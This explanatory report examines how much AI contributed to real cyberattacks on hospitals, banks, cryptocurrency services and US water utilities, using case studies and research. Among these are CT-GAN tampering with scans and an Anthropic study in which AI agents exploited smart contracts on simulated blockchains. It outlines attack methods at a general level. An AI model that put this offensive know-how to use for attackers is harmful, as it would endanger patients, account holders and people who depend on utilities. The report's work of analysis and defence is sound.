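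AI use is harder to rule out in these cases than in 2017, because an attacker may use a model to write a convincing email or fix some code without the hospital ever finding out. In 2025 a criminal used an AI agent in an extortion campaign whose victims included health organisations, and researchers have built ransomware that queries a language model as it runs. However, the public accounts of these three attacks give no sign of AI, and gangs had been shutting hospitals out of their records for years without it. If a model did help, the attackers probably didn't need it to cause the harm in Mississippi or Massachusetts.

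AI could still increase the number of attacks, but a rise alone would be poor evidence that it had. Annual ransomware attacks on US health organisations more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, before criminals had capable language models.

### Linking an attack to a death

In September 2020, ransomware encrypted 30 servers at the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, and the hospital stopped accepting ambulances. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, had to go to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. The detour delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. The attackers had apparently meant to hit the university, because they addressed their ransom note to it. When the police told the attackers that they had shut down a hospital, they handed over the decryption key.

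Newspapers described her as possibly the first person killed by ransomware, and prosecutors in Cologne investigated the attackers for negligent homicide. To bring that charge, they had to show that the delay had caused her death. After about two months, with medical experts' help, they concluded that she was so ill she would probably have died whichever hospital treated her. They dropped the homicide part of the case and kept looking for the hackers.

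The decision means that prosecutors could not prove the delay changed the outcome for this patient. It does not show that the attack was harmless, as is sometimes assumed. A hospital's safety review, like the one in London, can list a delay as a contributing factor without meeting that standard of proof. Almost any individual case will be hard to prove, because the patients most at risk from a delay are often the ones who might have died anyway.

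Researchers can partly avoid the difficulty by comparing death rates across many hospitals. The best study of this kind, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), links a database of ransomware attacks to bills from Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier version, a working paper of the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay), covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

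The study concentrates on patients who were already in a hospital bed when the attack began. Hospitals may admit different kinds of patients once an attack has started, which would distort the comparison, but they could not choose these patients in advance. Neprash and colleagues compared them with patients whose stays at the same hospital had ended during the five weeks before. That comparison is unfair by itself, since people with long stays are more likely to be in bed on any given day, and they tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state, outside the attacked hospital's own region, and subtracted one difference from the other:

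effect of the attack = difference at attacked hospitals − difference at comparison hospitals

After adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other factors, Neprash and colleagues estimated the effect at 1.27 percentage points, or about 13 extra deaths in hospital for every 1,000 such patients. The estimate was 1.40 points when they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group.

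Most summaries give this as a rise of 34–38%, including the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The percentages come from dividing the two estimates by the average death rate in each sample, about 3.7%:

1.27 ÷ 3.74 ≈ 34%, and 1.40 ÷ 3.64 ≈ 38%

But patients in bed on a given day die more often than that average, so the same 13 deaths would be a smaller proportional increase for them. The figure per 1,000 patients is therefore safer to quote.

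Even that figure is uncertain. Its standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000. Without the two largest attacks, the first estimate falls to 1.15 percentage points and is no longer significant at the 5% level. In the working paper, which used a broader group of comparison hospitals, McGlave and colleagues found a rise of 0.77 points, and a result at least that large would have a 7% probability if attacks had no effect. They also found no similar rise in deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Some of the extra patients who died in hospital may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, or the 30-day measure may be too imprecise to show an effect.

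Other results make a real effect more plausible. In the working paper, the estimate was larger for the 31 attacks in which news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, at between 1.28 and 1.87 points. It was larger still for Black patients, at about 2.2 points. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week, as one would expect if doctors could not send or view scans. But insurance bills do not record whether a patient died after a late scan or a wrong dose, so the study can estimate deaths but cannot explain how they happened. It also leaves out most younger patients and everyone whose ambulance went elsewhere.

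Some of those diverted patients end up at neighbouring hospitals. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments close to a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits rose 15%, from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Patients waited longer, and more of them left without seeing a doctor. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of published studies and social media posts, cites a finding from hospitals next to an attacked one that the share of patients with cardiac arrest outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%.

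Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. This and the cardiac arrest finding can both be true, since cardiac arrest must be treated within minutes and most hospital patients can wait longer. The cardiac arrest figures also come from very few patients. A single good outcome among 22 people would give 4.5%, so one or two more would have changed the percentage a great deal.

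The attacks in the mortality study took place before 2022 and did not depend on language models, so they are evidence of how much harm conventional malicious code can do when it takes away a hospital's information.

### Altered CT scans

Staff who cannot open a scan know it is missing and can repeat it or send the patient elsewhere. They have no such warning if the scan opens normally but has been altered. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested this in *CT-GAN*, using a learned model that adds lung cancer to CT scans or removes it.

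The model is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces images, the other learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve until the fakes are hard to recognise. To alter a scan, the attacker's software cuts a small block out of the lung image, and the network fills the gap with matching tissue, with or without a tumour. This takes milliseconds and can run automatically, so malware could change a scan on its way from the scanner to the radiologist. In a penetration test (an authorised break-in to find weaknesses), Mirsky and colleagues secretly intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital's network.

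Three experienced radiologists then read a mixture of real and altered scans without knowing that any had been altered. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour and found no cancer in 94% of those from which the model had removed one. After Mirsky and colleagues told them about the tampering, the radiologists read another 20 scans, half of them altered. Their error rates fell to 60% for added cancers and 87% for removed ones. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) also reports these figures. The warning helped less with removed tumours, presumably because nothing suspicious was left to see. However, each of these later percentages is based on only about 15 readings.

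Later work supports part of the result. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) used GANs to add or remove signs of breast cancer in mammograms. Specialist breast radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images, but they also became worse at recognising real ones. The altered images also largely fooled diagnostic software. The radiologists in this study had to spot fakes, whereas Mirsky and colleagues mainly measured wrong diagnoses, so it is not a direct repeat. Still, it suggests that the problem is not limited to one type of scan or to three particular readers.

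There appears to be no public report of anyone using the method on real patients. This is less reassuring than it would be for ransomware, because a hospital might mistake a successfully altered scan for an ordinary diagnostic error, whereas ransomware operators have to announce their attacks to get paid. But most criminals have little reason to try it. Locking a hospital's records is simpler and brings in money, while adding a false tumour to a scan helps only someone who wants to harm a particular patient, commit insurance fraud or damage trust in a hospital.

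A misread scan would not always lead to the wrong treatment, because doctors usually take a tissue sample before they treat a suspected lung cancer. Adding a fake tumour to a scan might put a healthy patient through weeks of fear and an invasive test, but probably not an operation for cancer. Erasing a real tumour from a scan is more dangerous, because the patient may go home untreated. Hospitals could catch both kinds of tampering if the scanner attached a digital signature to each image, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the image afterwards.

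The model made a difference in this experiment because a skilled person could edit a scan by hand, but would have to change many neighbouring slices consistently and could not do it in the moments before a radiologist opened the file. Under the removal test, the experiment belongs under "cheaper, faster or wider", and it comes close to "necessary" if an attacker wants to alter many scans convincingly as they arrive. Harming a patient through false records may not require this much effort. Without AI, someone with the same network access could swap two patients' scans or change a line in a written report.

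## Theft and disruption in banking and cryptocurrency

Money in a bank is an entry in the bank's records, so a false payment order moves money as soon as the bank accepts it and changes the entries. This makes money an easier target for software than medical scans or industrial equipment. A false scan harms a patient only if a doctor believes it and acts on it, and an attack on equipment can require understanding how a centrifuge works or waiting for a tank to fill.

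The victim's loss depends on whether anyone can reverse the transfer. Suppose a company's bank sends $1 million to a stranger's account at another bank. If the company notices in time, the second bank can freeze the account and return whatever money is still there. If the stranger has already withdrawn $900,000, the bank can return only $100,000, and the company must try to recover the rest through the police and the courts.

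Cryptocurrency relies on thousands of computers, rather than a bank, to keep copies of a shared record called a blockchain. These computers accept any transfer that carries a valid digital signature, which the owner makes with a secret number called a private key. They cannot check whether the owner meant to sign. Once the network has confirmed a transfer, normally nobody can cancel it.

### Bangladesh Bank

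In February 2016 hackers tried to steal about $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. They had broken into its network about a year earlier through spearphishing emails that looked like job applications. Accomplices had opened accounts under false names at a bank branch in Manila. Banks send each other payment orders through a messaging network called SWIFT. The hackers waited until a Thursday evening, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, and then used the central bank's own SWIFT system to send 35 orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of the central bank's reserves.

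The orders came through the correct system with the correct credentials, so the New York Fed had no technical reason to doubt that they were genuine. It first rejected them because they did not name the banks that would pass the money on. The hackers added the names and resubmitted the orders, and five of them, worth $101 million, went through.

The New York Fed held back the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million, largely by luck. The Manila branch was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also the name of a shipping business under US sanctions against Iran, so the screening software flagged the orders and staff reviewed them. One of the five orders that went through sent $20 million to a Sri Lankan charity, but the hackers had misspelled "foundation" in its name as "fandation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, asked about the spelling, and the money was returned.

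To delay discovery, the hackers used malware that hid the orders from Bangladesh Bank's records and stopped a printer that normally produced a paper copy of each SWIFT message. Staff assumed it was an ordinary printer fault. By the time they had fixed it and read the questions from New York, it was the weekend there, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. Requests to stop the payments reached the Manila bank before it opened on Tuesday, but the branch still paid out most of the money that day. Much of it went through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not cover at the time. Bangladesh had recovered about $15 million by the end of the year.

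No AI was involved in the theft. A language model today would probably correct "fandation" and might flag the missing bank names, so it could help a similar gang with the clerical work. It would have had less reason to flag Jupiter Street, because the address was correct. The accounts in Manila and the trips to the casinos required people.

### Bybit

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, was more than 18 times as large. Bybit kept much of its customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a wallet that released funds only after several people had signed the transaction. Each signer's key was on a separate device, so a thief could not have withdrawn the ether with one stolen key.

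On 21 February 2025 the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets, using a web page supplied by an outside company, Safe. Attackers had got into a Safe developer's computer earlier that month and had since changed the page. For Bybit's wallet, but not for other customers' wallets, the page displayed the routine transfer while sending the signers' devices a different instruction. The devices showed this instruction as computer code that is very hard for a person to interpret, and the signers approved it. It replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written, and they took about 400,000 ether.

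Bybit's signers saw false information on a screen, like the operator in the water tank attack, but here the victims gave the harmful command themselves, with genuine signatures. Requiring several signatures protected Bybit against a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but all the signers relied on the same web page. They could have caught the change by reading the transaction on a second, independent system.

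The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), issued five days after the theft, attributed it to North Korean hackers the bureau calls TraderTraitor. The hackers had already converted some of the stolen ether into Bitcoin and other currencies and spread it across thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The FBI published a list of addresses and asked the cryptocurrency industry to block transactions from them, according to NK News' *US confirms North Korea behind record-breaking $1.5B crypto heist from Bybit* (2025).

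This kind of blocking is weaker than a recall between banks because it works only when the thieves try to use a business that cooperates, and they can see the published list too. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that companies had frozen just under 4% of the money and that investigators had lost track of more than a quarter. About $43 million was recovered because it was in a type of token that its issuer could still control during a waiting period.

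After the Bybit theft, some people asked Ethereum's users to rewrite the transaction record and return the money. Users had done this once, in 2016, after a theft of about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. But that fund's rules had locked the stolen ether for weeks, which gave users time to debate and change the software. Bybit's ether started moving within hours and soon became mixed with other people's trades, so reversing the theft would have meant undoing those trades too. Bybit's customers did not lose their deposits. Coinspeaker's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft* reports that Bybit stayed open and borrowed from other exchanges to fill the gap.

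No known step in the attack required AI. The attackers deceived a developer, altered a web page and waited for one customer to use it, and skilled people had done all of this before. A model might have helped them study Safe's code, but it could hardly have increased the amount stolen, because the attackers emptied the wallet.

### Arup's video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, purportedly from the chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with synthetic versions of the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million), and discovered the fraud about a week later after checking with head office.

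Hong Kong police thought that the fraudsters had made the fake participants in advance from publicly available videos. The fake participants asked the employee to introduce himself, gave instructions and ended the call without holding a conversation, and the fraudsters sent the remaining orders by message. AI was therefore used for only a small part of the fraud, but at an important moment, when the victim already had doubts. Employees who distrust an email are often told to speak to the sender. The employee seemed to have done that and to have seen other colleagues treat the request as normal.

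Fraudsters have stolen similar amounts without synthetic faces. The US electronics company Ubiquiti lost $46.7 million in 2015 to people who impersonated staff by email. In 2024, Americans reported to the FBI about $2.8 billion in losses from this type of fraud, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier. In 2015 and 2016, before criminals could generate synthetic faces for video calls, a gang impersonated the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, on Skype. A man in a silicone mask made the calls from a dimly lit imitation of the minister's office. The gang took more than €50 million from wealthy people who thought they were paying ransoms for French hostages.

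The Arup fraud falls under "cheaper, faster or wider" in the removal test. The gang with the mask needed an actor and a set, and had to impersonate someone the victims did not know well. Software can copy the colleagues an employee sees every week and fill a meeting with them. Both frauds would have failed if the victims had called the supposed sender back, before paying, on a number from the company's own directory. Once Arup's money had spent a week moving between accounts, the banks had little chance of recovering it by reversing transfers.

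### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its own code. Some contracts exchange currencies, and others lend to anyone who deposits enough collateral. No employee approves the payments. The code is usually public, so a thief can study it for mistakes, and the blockchain will process a withdrawal that exploits one like any other. In November 2025, for example, someone stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading service whose contracts rounded certain amounts in the wrong direction.

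This task suits AI agents unusually well because an agent can read the program, write an attack, run it on a copy of the blockchain and see at once whether it made money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how well agents do this in a 2025 research project for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They collected 405 contracts that people had attacked between 2020 and 2025. For each one, they gave the agent the contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the theft, so that no attack ran on a live blockchain. The agent had an hour to find the flaw and write a working attack. It succeeded if it ended with at least 0.1 more of the blockchain's own currency than it started with.

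| Contracts | Tested | Exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts with known thefts, 2020–2025 | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Those attacked after the models' training data ended | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

The first result combines the output of ten models. It is hard to interpret alone because the models may have learned about the older thefts from internet descriptions in their training data. The second group mostly avoids this problem because its contracts are newer. The agents exploited 56% of them, compared with 51% of the whole set, so memory of published attacks doesn't seem to be the main reason for their success.

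The third test is closer to what a criminal would face. Xiao and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts from one blockchain, each linked to at least $1,000 in tradable funds. Both agents found two previously unknown flaws. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a user's reward also added to the user's balance, so anyone could call it repeatedly and sell the extra tokens. In the other, anyone could claim fees if the owner had not named a recipient for them.

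Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 each:

$3,694 taken − $3,476 spent = $218 profit

That profit is tiny and leaves out the researchers' time. It also depended heavily on timing, since the first flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000 at its peak in June, four months before the test. Most of the cost went on contracts where the agent found nothing, so an attacker who could skip unpromising contracts or use a cheaper model would make more money. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about two-thirds.

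People found these two flaws as well. A volunteer rescued the money in the first contract while the researchers were trying to arrange the same thing, and a real attacker used the second flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it. Nobody knows whether that attacker used AI. Under the removal test, the experiment is good evidence for "cheaper" and "wider", because a person could have found either flaw but would not have carefully read 2,849 contracts for $1.22 each.

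The simulated takings are a poor guide to what criminals could earn. Xiao and colleagues chose the 405 contracts because they were known to be vulnerable, whereas a thief would also have to pay for failed searches. The agents started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, far more than most thieves own, although a thief can sometimes borrow a large sum for the length of a single transaction. The blockchain was also a frozen copy. On the real one, owners may pause a contract, rival traders run software that watches for profitable transactions and tries to get in first, and a thief who succeeds must still launder the money.

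A few large thefts also dominate the totals. Two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million, which leaves roughly $370,000 for the other 17. Xiao and colleagues calculated that takings on the 2025 contracts had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but that rate probably depends heavily on when a model first exploited those two contracts and how much of their money it took. On one of them, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw, because Opus attacked every pool of money with that flaw. The share of contracts exploited, which rose from 2% to 56% in the same year, is better evidence of progress.

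The benchmark also omits thefts that depend on stolen keys or on deceiving people. Solving every problem in it would therefore not show that an agent could repeat the Bybit theft, in which the attackers had to break into a developer's computer and fool the signers.

OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published a similar benchmark, EVMbench, in February 2026, built from about 120 flaws that human reviewers had found in contracts. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.3-Codex model completed just over 70% of the tasks that required a working attack, compared with about 32% for GPT-5, released six months earlier. This supports the finding that models are improving quickly. Like the first two tests in the Anthropic project, EVMbench uses known flaws, so it does not measure how much a model would earn by searching for new ones.

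### An outage at 300 banks

An attacker can also stop payments without stealing anything. On 31 July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs banking software for small lenders in India. The National Payments Corporation of India, which operates the country's main retail payment systems, disconnected C-Edge to keep the infection from spreading. Customers of about 300 cooperative and rural banks could not withdraw cash from ATMs or pay by phone until the corporation reconnected C-Edge the next day.

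As with Synnovis in London, a problem at one supplier disrupted its customers, and a precaution caused part of the outage. The 300 banks handled only around 0.5% of the country's payments by volume, so the outage had little effect on the wider financial system.

An outage is easier to put right than a theft. Balances were unchanged, and most people could make their payments a day late. The outage hurt those who needed money that day, and rural customers often have no second bank account to fall back on. Conventional ransomware caused the disruption, and AI had no known role in it.

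### False news and share prices

A false news report can make share prices fall even if nobody breaks into a bank or an exchange. On 23 April 2013, hackers who supported the Syrian government took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, after tricking staff into giving up a password. They posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The main US share indices fell by about 1% within minutes, briefly cutting about $136 billion from the value of the S&P 500 companies. Some of the selling came from trading programs that react to words in the news. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen.

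On 22 May 2023, a probably AI-generated image of black smoke beside what looked like the Pentagon spread on the same network. Several accounts with paid verification marks shared it, including one whose name suggested a link to the news company Bloomberg. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and recovered after the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

Stocks fell less after the AI-made picture than after a single sentence from a trusted account. Two cases can't establish a rule, and some of the movement in 2023 may have been a response to talks about the US government's debt limit. But the comparison suggests that the supposed source of the news mattered more than how vivid it was. The image belongs under "absent or unnecessary", because anyone with ordinary editing software or an old photograph of a fire could have tried the same hoax. AI could make a difference if someone used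 it to produce many consistent fake reports at once, with pictures, witnesses and official statements, so that a denial took longer to convince people.

The index recovered in both cases, but the trades stood. Exchanges generally cancel trades only when the price is far from its recent level, and a fall of 1% is too small. Anyone who sold at the bottom permanently lost money to the buyer.

### Warnings from regulators in 2026

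Financial regulators warned repeatedly in 2026 that the newest AI models would make attacks on banks faster and cheaper. Much of their concern followed Anthropic's restricted release in April of Claude Mythos, which performed far better than earlier models on simulated networks. In May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury said that current models might already exceed skilled practitioners at some cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, issued a formal warning dated 25 June.

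The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes how AI could shorten the time banks have to patch their software. When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Banks have usually had time to test a patch before installing it, because turning the flaw into a working attack took skilled people days or weeks. The ESRB reports that the latest models can do it in well under a day.

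If a bank needs five days to test and install a patch and attackers need three weeks to build an attack, the bank finishes first. If a model builds the attack in six hours, the bank is exposed for four days and 18 hours. The bank can shorten that time by testing less, but then it is more likely to install a patch that breaks its own systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost the largest 500 US companies more than $5 billion. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said in June that patching could add to the problems if firms rushed it.

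The FSB's main worry is an attack that disrupts many firms at once. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors at the end of August. In announcing the letter, the FSB (2026) called AI's effect on cyber risk "the most immediate concern" about the new models. Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). C-Edge was a small example of this. Disruption at a supplier to large banks could cause much more damage, with or without AI.

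So far the warnings rest mainly on tests of the models. The ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on how attackers use them in practice, and it attaches no probability to the three scenarios it describes to help regulators plan. In the mildest scenario, criminals use advanced models to steal from smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. The banks mostly survive, several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. Cryptocurrency could plausibly suffer first because its thefts are so hard to reverse.

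The European Central Bank (ECB) found that malicious acts caused relatively few of the serious cyber incidents at euro-zone banks from January 2025 to September 2026, and that most of the incidents had little effect. About a fifth of incidents began at outside suppliers, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). The Reserve Bank of New Zealand said in November that recent incidents at the country's payment and settlement systems were within expected levels. However, the ECB's head of banking supervision, Claudia Buch, told European legislators that attacks on euro-zone banks had increased considerably over the past year, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *مسؤولة في «المركزي الأوروبي» تحذِّر من تصاعد الهجمات السيبرانية على بنوك المنطقة*. These statements are compatible if banks are stopping most of the extra attacks before they become major incidents.

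Some published figures don't show how much AI contributed. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, cites CrowdStrike's finding that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025. That count includes attackers who used AI for something they could have done without it, and CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks. EU financial firms reported nearly 5,500 serious IT incidents between January 2025 and September 2026, but *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (Dagens PS, 2026) notes that these include many kinds of failure and cautions against blaming them all on AI.

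Yong's own conclusion fits the middle result of the removal test. He writes that AI "does not fundamentally change the foundations of cyber resilience", but that banks have to carry out the established practices much faster (quoted in News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks*, 2026). Many banks do not carry out these practices well even at the old speed. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that an ECB review found cyber and IT weaknesses at 92% of the lenders it examined.

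Keeping the most capable models away from criminals may give banks some time, though perhaps not much. The ECB found that Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cyber tests within four months of its release, but only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026). Users can often download and modify those models, so their makers cannot withdraw them.

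Banks are also becoming more willing to interrupt their own services. PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026) reports that Daniele Tonella, chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said in December that the bank turns systems off at the first sign of trouble because it considers an intrusion worse than a few hours without a service. This is sensible when a stolen payment may be impossible to recover, but it also means customers could lose access to their money more often, even if attackers steal nothing. The ECB wants banks and authorities to tell customers to keep enough cash at home.

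## The 2026 attacks on water systems and refrigeration

In July and October 2026, attackers interfered with water pumps and supermarket freezers by changing settings on the controllers that run them. Such equipment is harder to switch off for a few hours than a bank's systems. In August, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for industrial controllers, but the warning doesn't show that AI caused these attacks.

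### Aliquippa and Muleshoe

Small water utilities were known to be easy targets. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers took over an Israeli-made controller at a station that boosts water pressure near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made its screen display an anti-Israel message. Staff switched the station to manual operation, and customers kept their water. US agencies concluded that the attackers probably got in because the controller was reachable from the internet and had a weak password. Within a week the agencies publicly tied the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the country's armed forces. Boero (2026) reports in *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* that at least 75 American controllers were compromised in late 2023.

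In January 2024 hackers made a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes in Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people. A pro-Russian group posted a video of someone changing values on the utility's control screen. Staff disconnected the system and ran it by hand. Mandiant found close ties between the group and Sandworm, the Russian hackers behind the Ukrainian blackouts, but could not confirm that Sandworm had carried out the attack. Both attacks took little skill, and neither had any known connection with AI.

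### The July attacks in the United States

On a Monday morning in late July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the pump at the town's treatment plant was not working. According to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, crews took the plant offline to find the cause, and the city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while they drew on a local storage tank. Workers then took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours.

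The tank gave them time to do this. Suppose a town of that size uses 300 litres per person per day, and its tank holds 200 cubic metres when the pump stops:

1,700 × 0.3 m³ ÷ 24 hours ≈ 21 m³ per hour

200 m³ ÷ 21 m³ per hour ≈ 9.5 hours

A two-hour pump repair is not an emergency unless the tank is nearly empty, or the pump fails at night and nobody notices until morning.

Braham soon learned from the state's IT staff that other places had the same problem. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, briefly declared a state of emergency. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pump station failed overnight and officials told residents to boil their water. NPR also reports outages in New Jersey and Michigan. Boil-water notices like Clayton County's are a precaution, because untreated groundwater can seep into cracked pipes when the pressure inside drops. The notice did not mean that hackers had poisoned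 the supply, and a Vermont operator told NPR that doing so remotely might be difficult.

Published counts of the attacks use different units, either states or individual water systems. An FBI alert on 30 July described incidents at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven states. By 6 August the number of states had risen to at least a dozen, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that hackers had targeted in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. CISA's figure includes all targeted systems, whether or not they lost service. Even so, Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told NPR that he could not recall another time when attacks had affected operations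 at so many targets at once.

CISA found that the attackers had changed passwords to lock operators out of their PLCs and disconnected some controllers by changing their network addresses. The attackers in Poland had done much the same to communication devices at wind and solar farms. That attack did not interrupt generation, but some of the American water systems lost pressure.

After attackers change the password on a pump's controller, the controller may keep running its program while operators lose the ability to see or correct what it does. Changing the controller's network address can cause more trouble because controllers at different sites often depend on each other. If the controller at a water tower can no longer report the level, the one at the pumping station may stop the pump or leave it running until the tower overflows. Either failure would fit the effects in the FBI alert,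 which Beth's *What happens if the water stops flowing?* summarises as loss of pressure in some places and flooding.

Manual operation worked because somebody could still drive to the pump and switch it on. It is tiring to keep up because a person has to check the tank level and run the pump at hours when the controller would normally do both, and some small utilities have only one or two operators. CISA reported that some utilities had to operate manually for a sustained period.

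### Who attacked the water systems

The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since the end of February, and by early August officials suspected an Iranian link to the attacks, CBS News reported. An unnamed expert told NPR that intelligence tied the attacks to the Revolutionary Guards, and called them opportunistic. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), an analysis for the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the attacks Iranian without qualification and describes them as "months in the making". The Register, a technology news site, wrote that a single Iranian state group was probably responsible. TechRadar relayed this as speculation and noted that CISA had named nobody.

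In November, US Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin told Congress in written testimony that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American networks since the war began and were concentrating more on sectors such as water and energy, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. UA.News' *US Homeland Security Secretary says Iran carried out cyberattacks on infrastructure* says earlier incidents had mostly caused limited local disruption through poorly protected control systems. The July attacks fit that description, but neither outlet reports that Mullin singled them out. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, still described the Iranian link as suspected in November.

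Iran is the most likely culprit. It had a motive, and hackers working for it had attacked the same kind of equipment before. But much of the public case against it comes from unnamed sources and general statements, and neither the Iranian government nor CyberAv3ngers had claimed the attacks when NPR reported on them. The group's silence is a little surprising because it had publicized its earlier attacks, but it doesn't prove or disprove Iran's involvement.

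### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint warning about a widely used family of industrial controllers. The agencies said hackers were looking for Siemens PLCs that anyone could reach over the internet and that ran outdated software or had poor protection. Some of the controllers still had factory-set or minimal login settings. The hackers used AI to write scripts from public information about the controllers, built the scripts on freely available automation code, and disguised them as ordinary monitoring software.

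The scripts could read and change a controller's memory. Reading it helps an attacker work out which stored value belongs to which pump or valve. The agencies had also seen attempts to change values, "potentially" to explore the equipment, test the scripts or prepare for a later attack. They judged that the hackers were probably carrying out long-term reconnaissance and developing the means to disrupt infrastructure. They warned of possible consequences such as damaged equipment and danger to workers. The danger to workers is especially important because the targeted models include safety controllers, the kind of equipment that Triton attacked in Saudi Arabia.

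None of this shows that AI caused the July outages. The agencies do not mention those outages or name a country, and they describe the Siemens activity as part of a wider pattern of attacks on PLCs. The claimed link between AI and the outages comes mainly from press coverage. Sabin (2026) writes in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had "played a key role" in the water attacks. But PLCs from many manufacturers could fit that description, and targeting the same type of device is weak evidence that two attacks used the same script. Attackers can also often change a controller's password or network address through its normal settings, without writing code.

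The same hackers may still have been involved in both. Investigators could establish this by finding one of the AI-generated scripts, or the server that sent it, in the records of a utility that lost its pumps in July. They would then have to work out whether the script caused the outage or only helped the hackers explore the network.

The American warning describes the scripts as AI-generated without giving evidence, whereas CERT Polska gave its reasons for attributing part of the Polish wiper script to a language model. The agencies may have good evidence they cannot publish, but without it outsiders cannot check how much of the code came from a model.

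### A power plant in Britain

On 22 August, The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days at about the time the American water attacks began. Sabin, who relays the report, adds that the shutdown did not affect the country's wider electricity supply.

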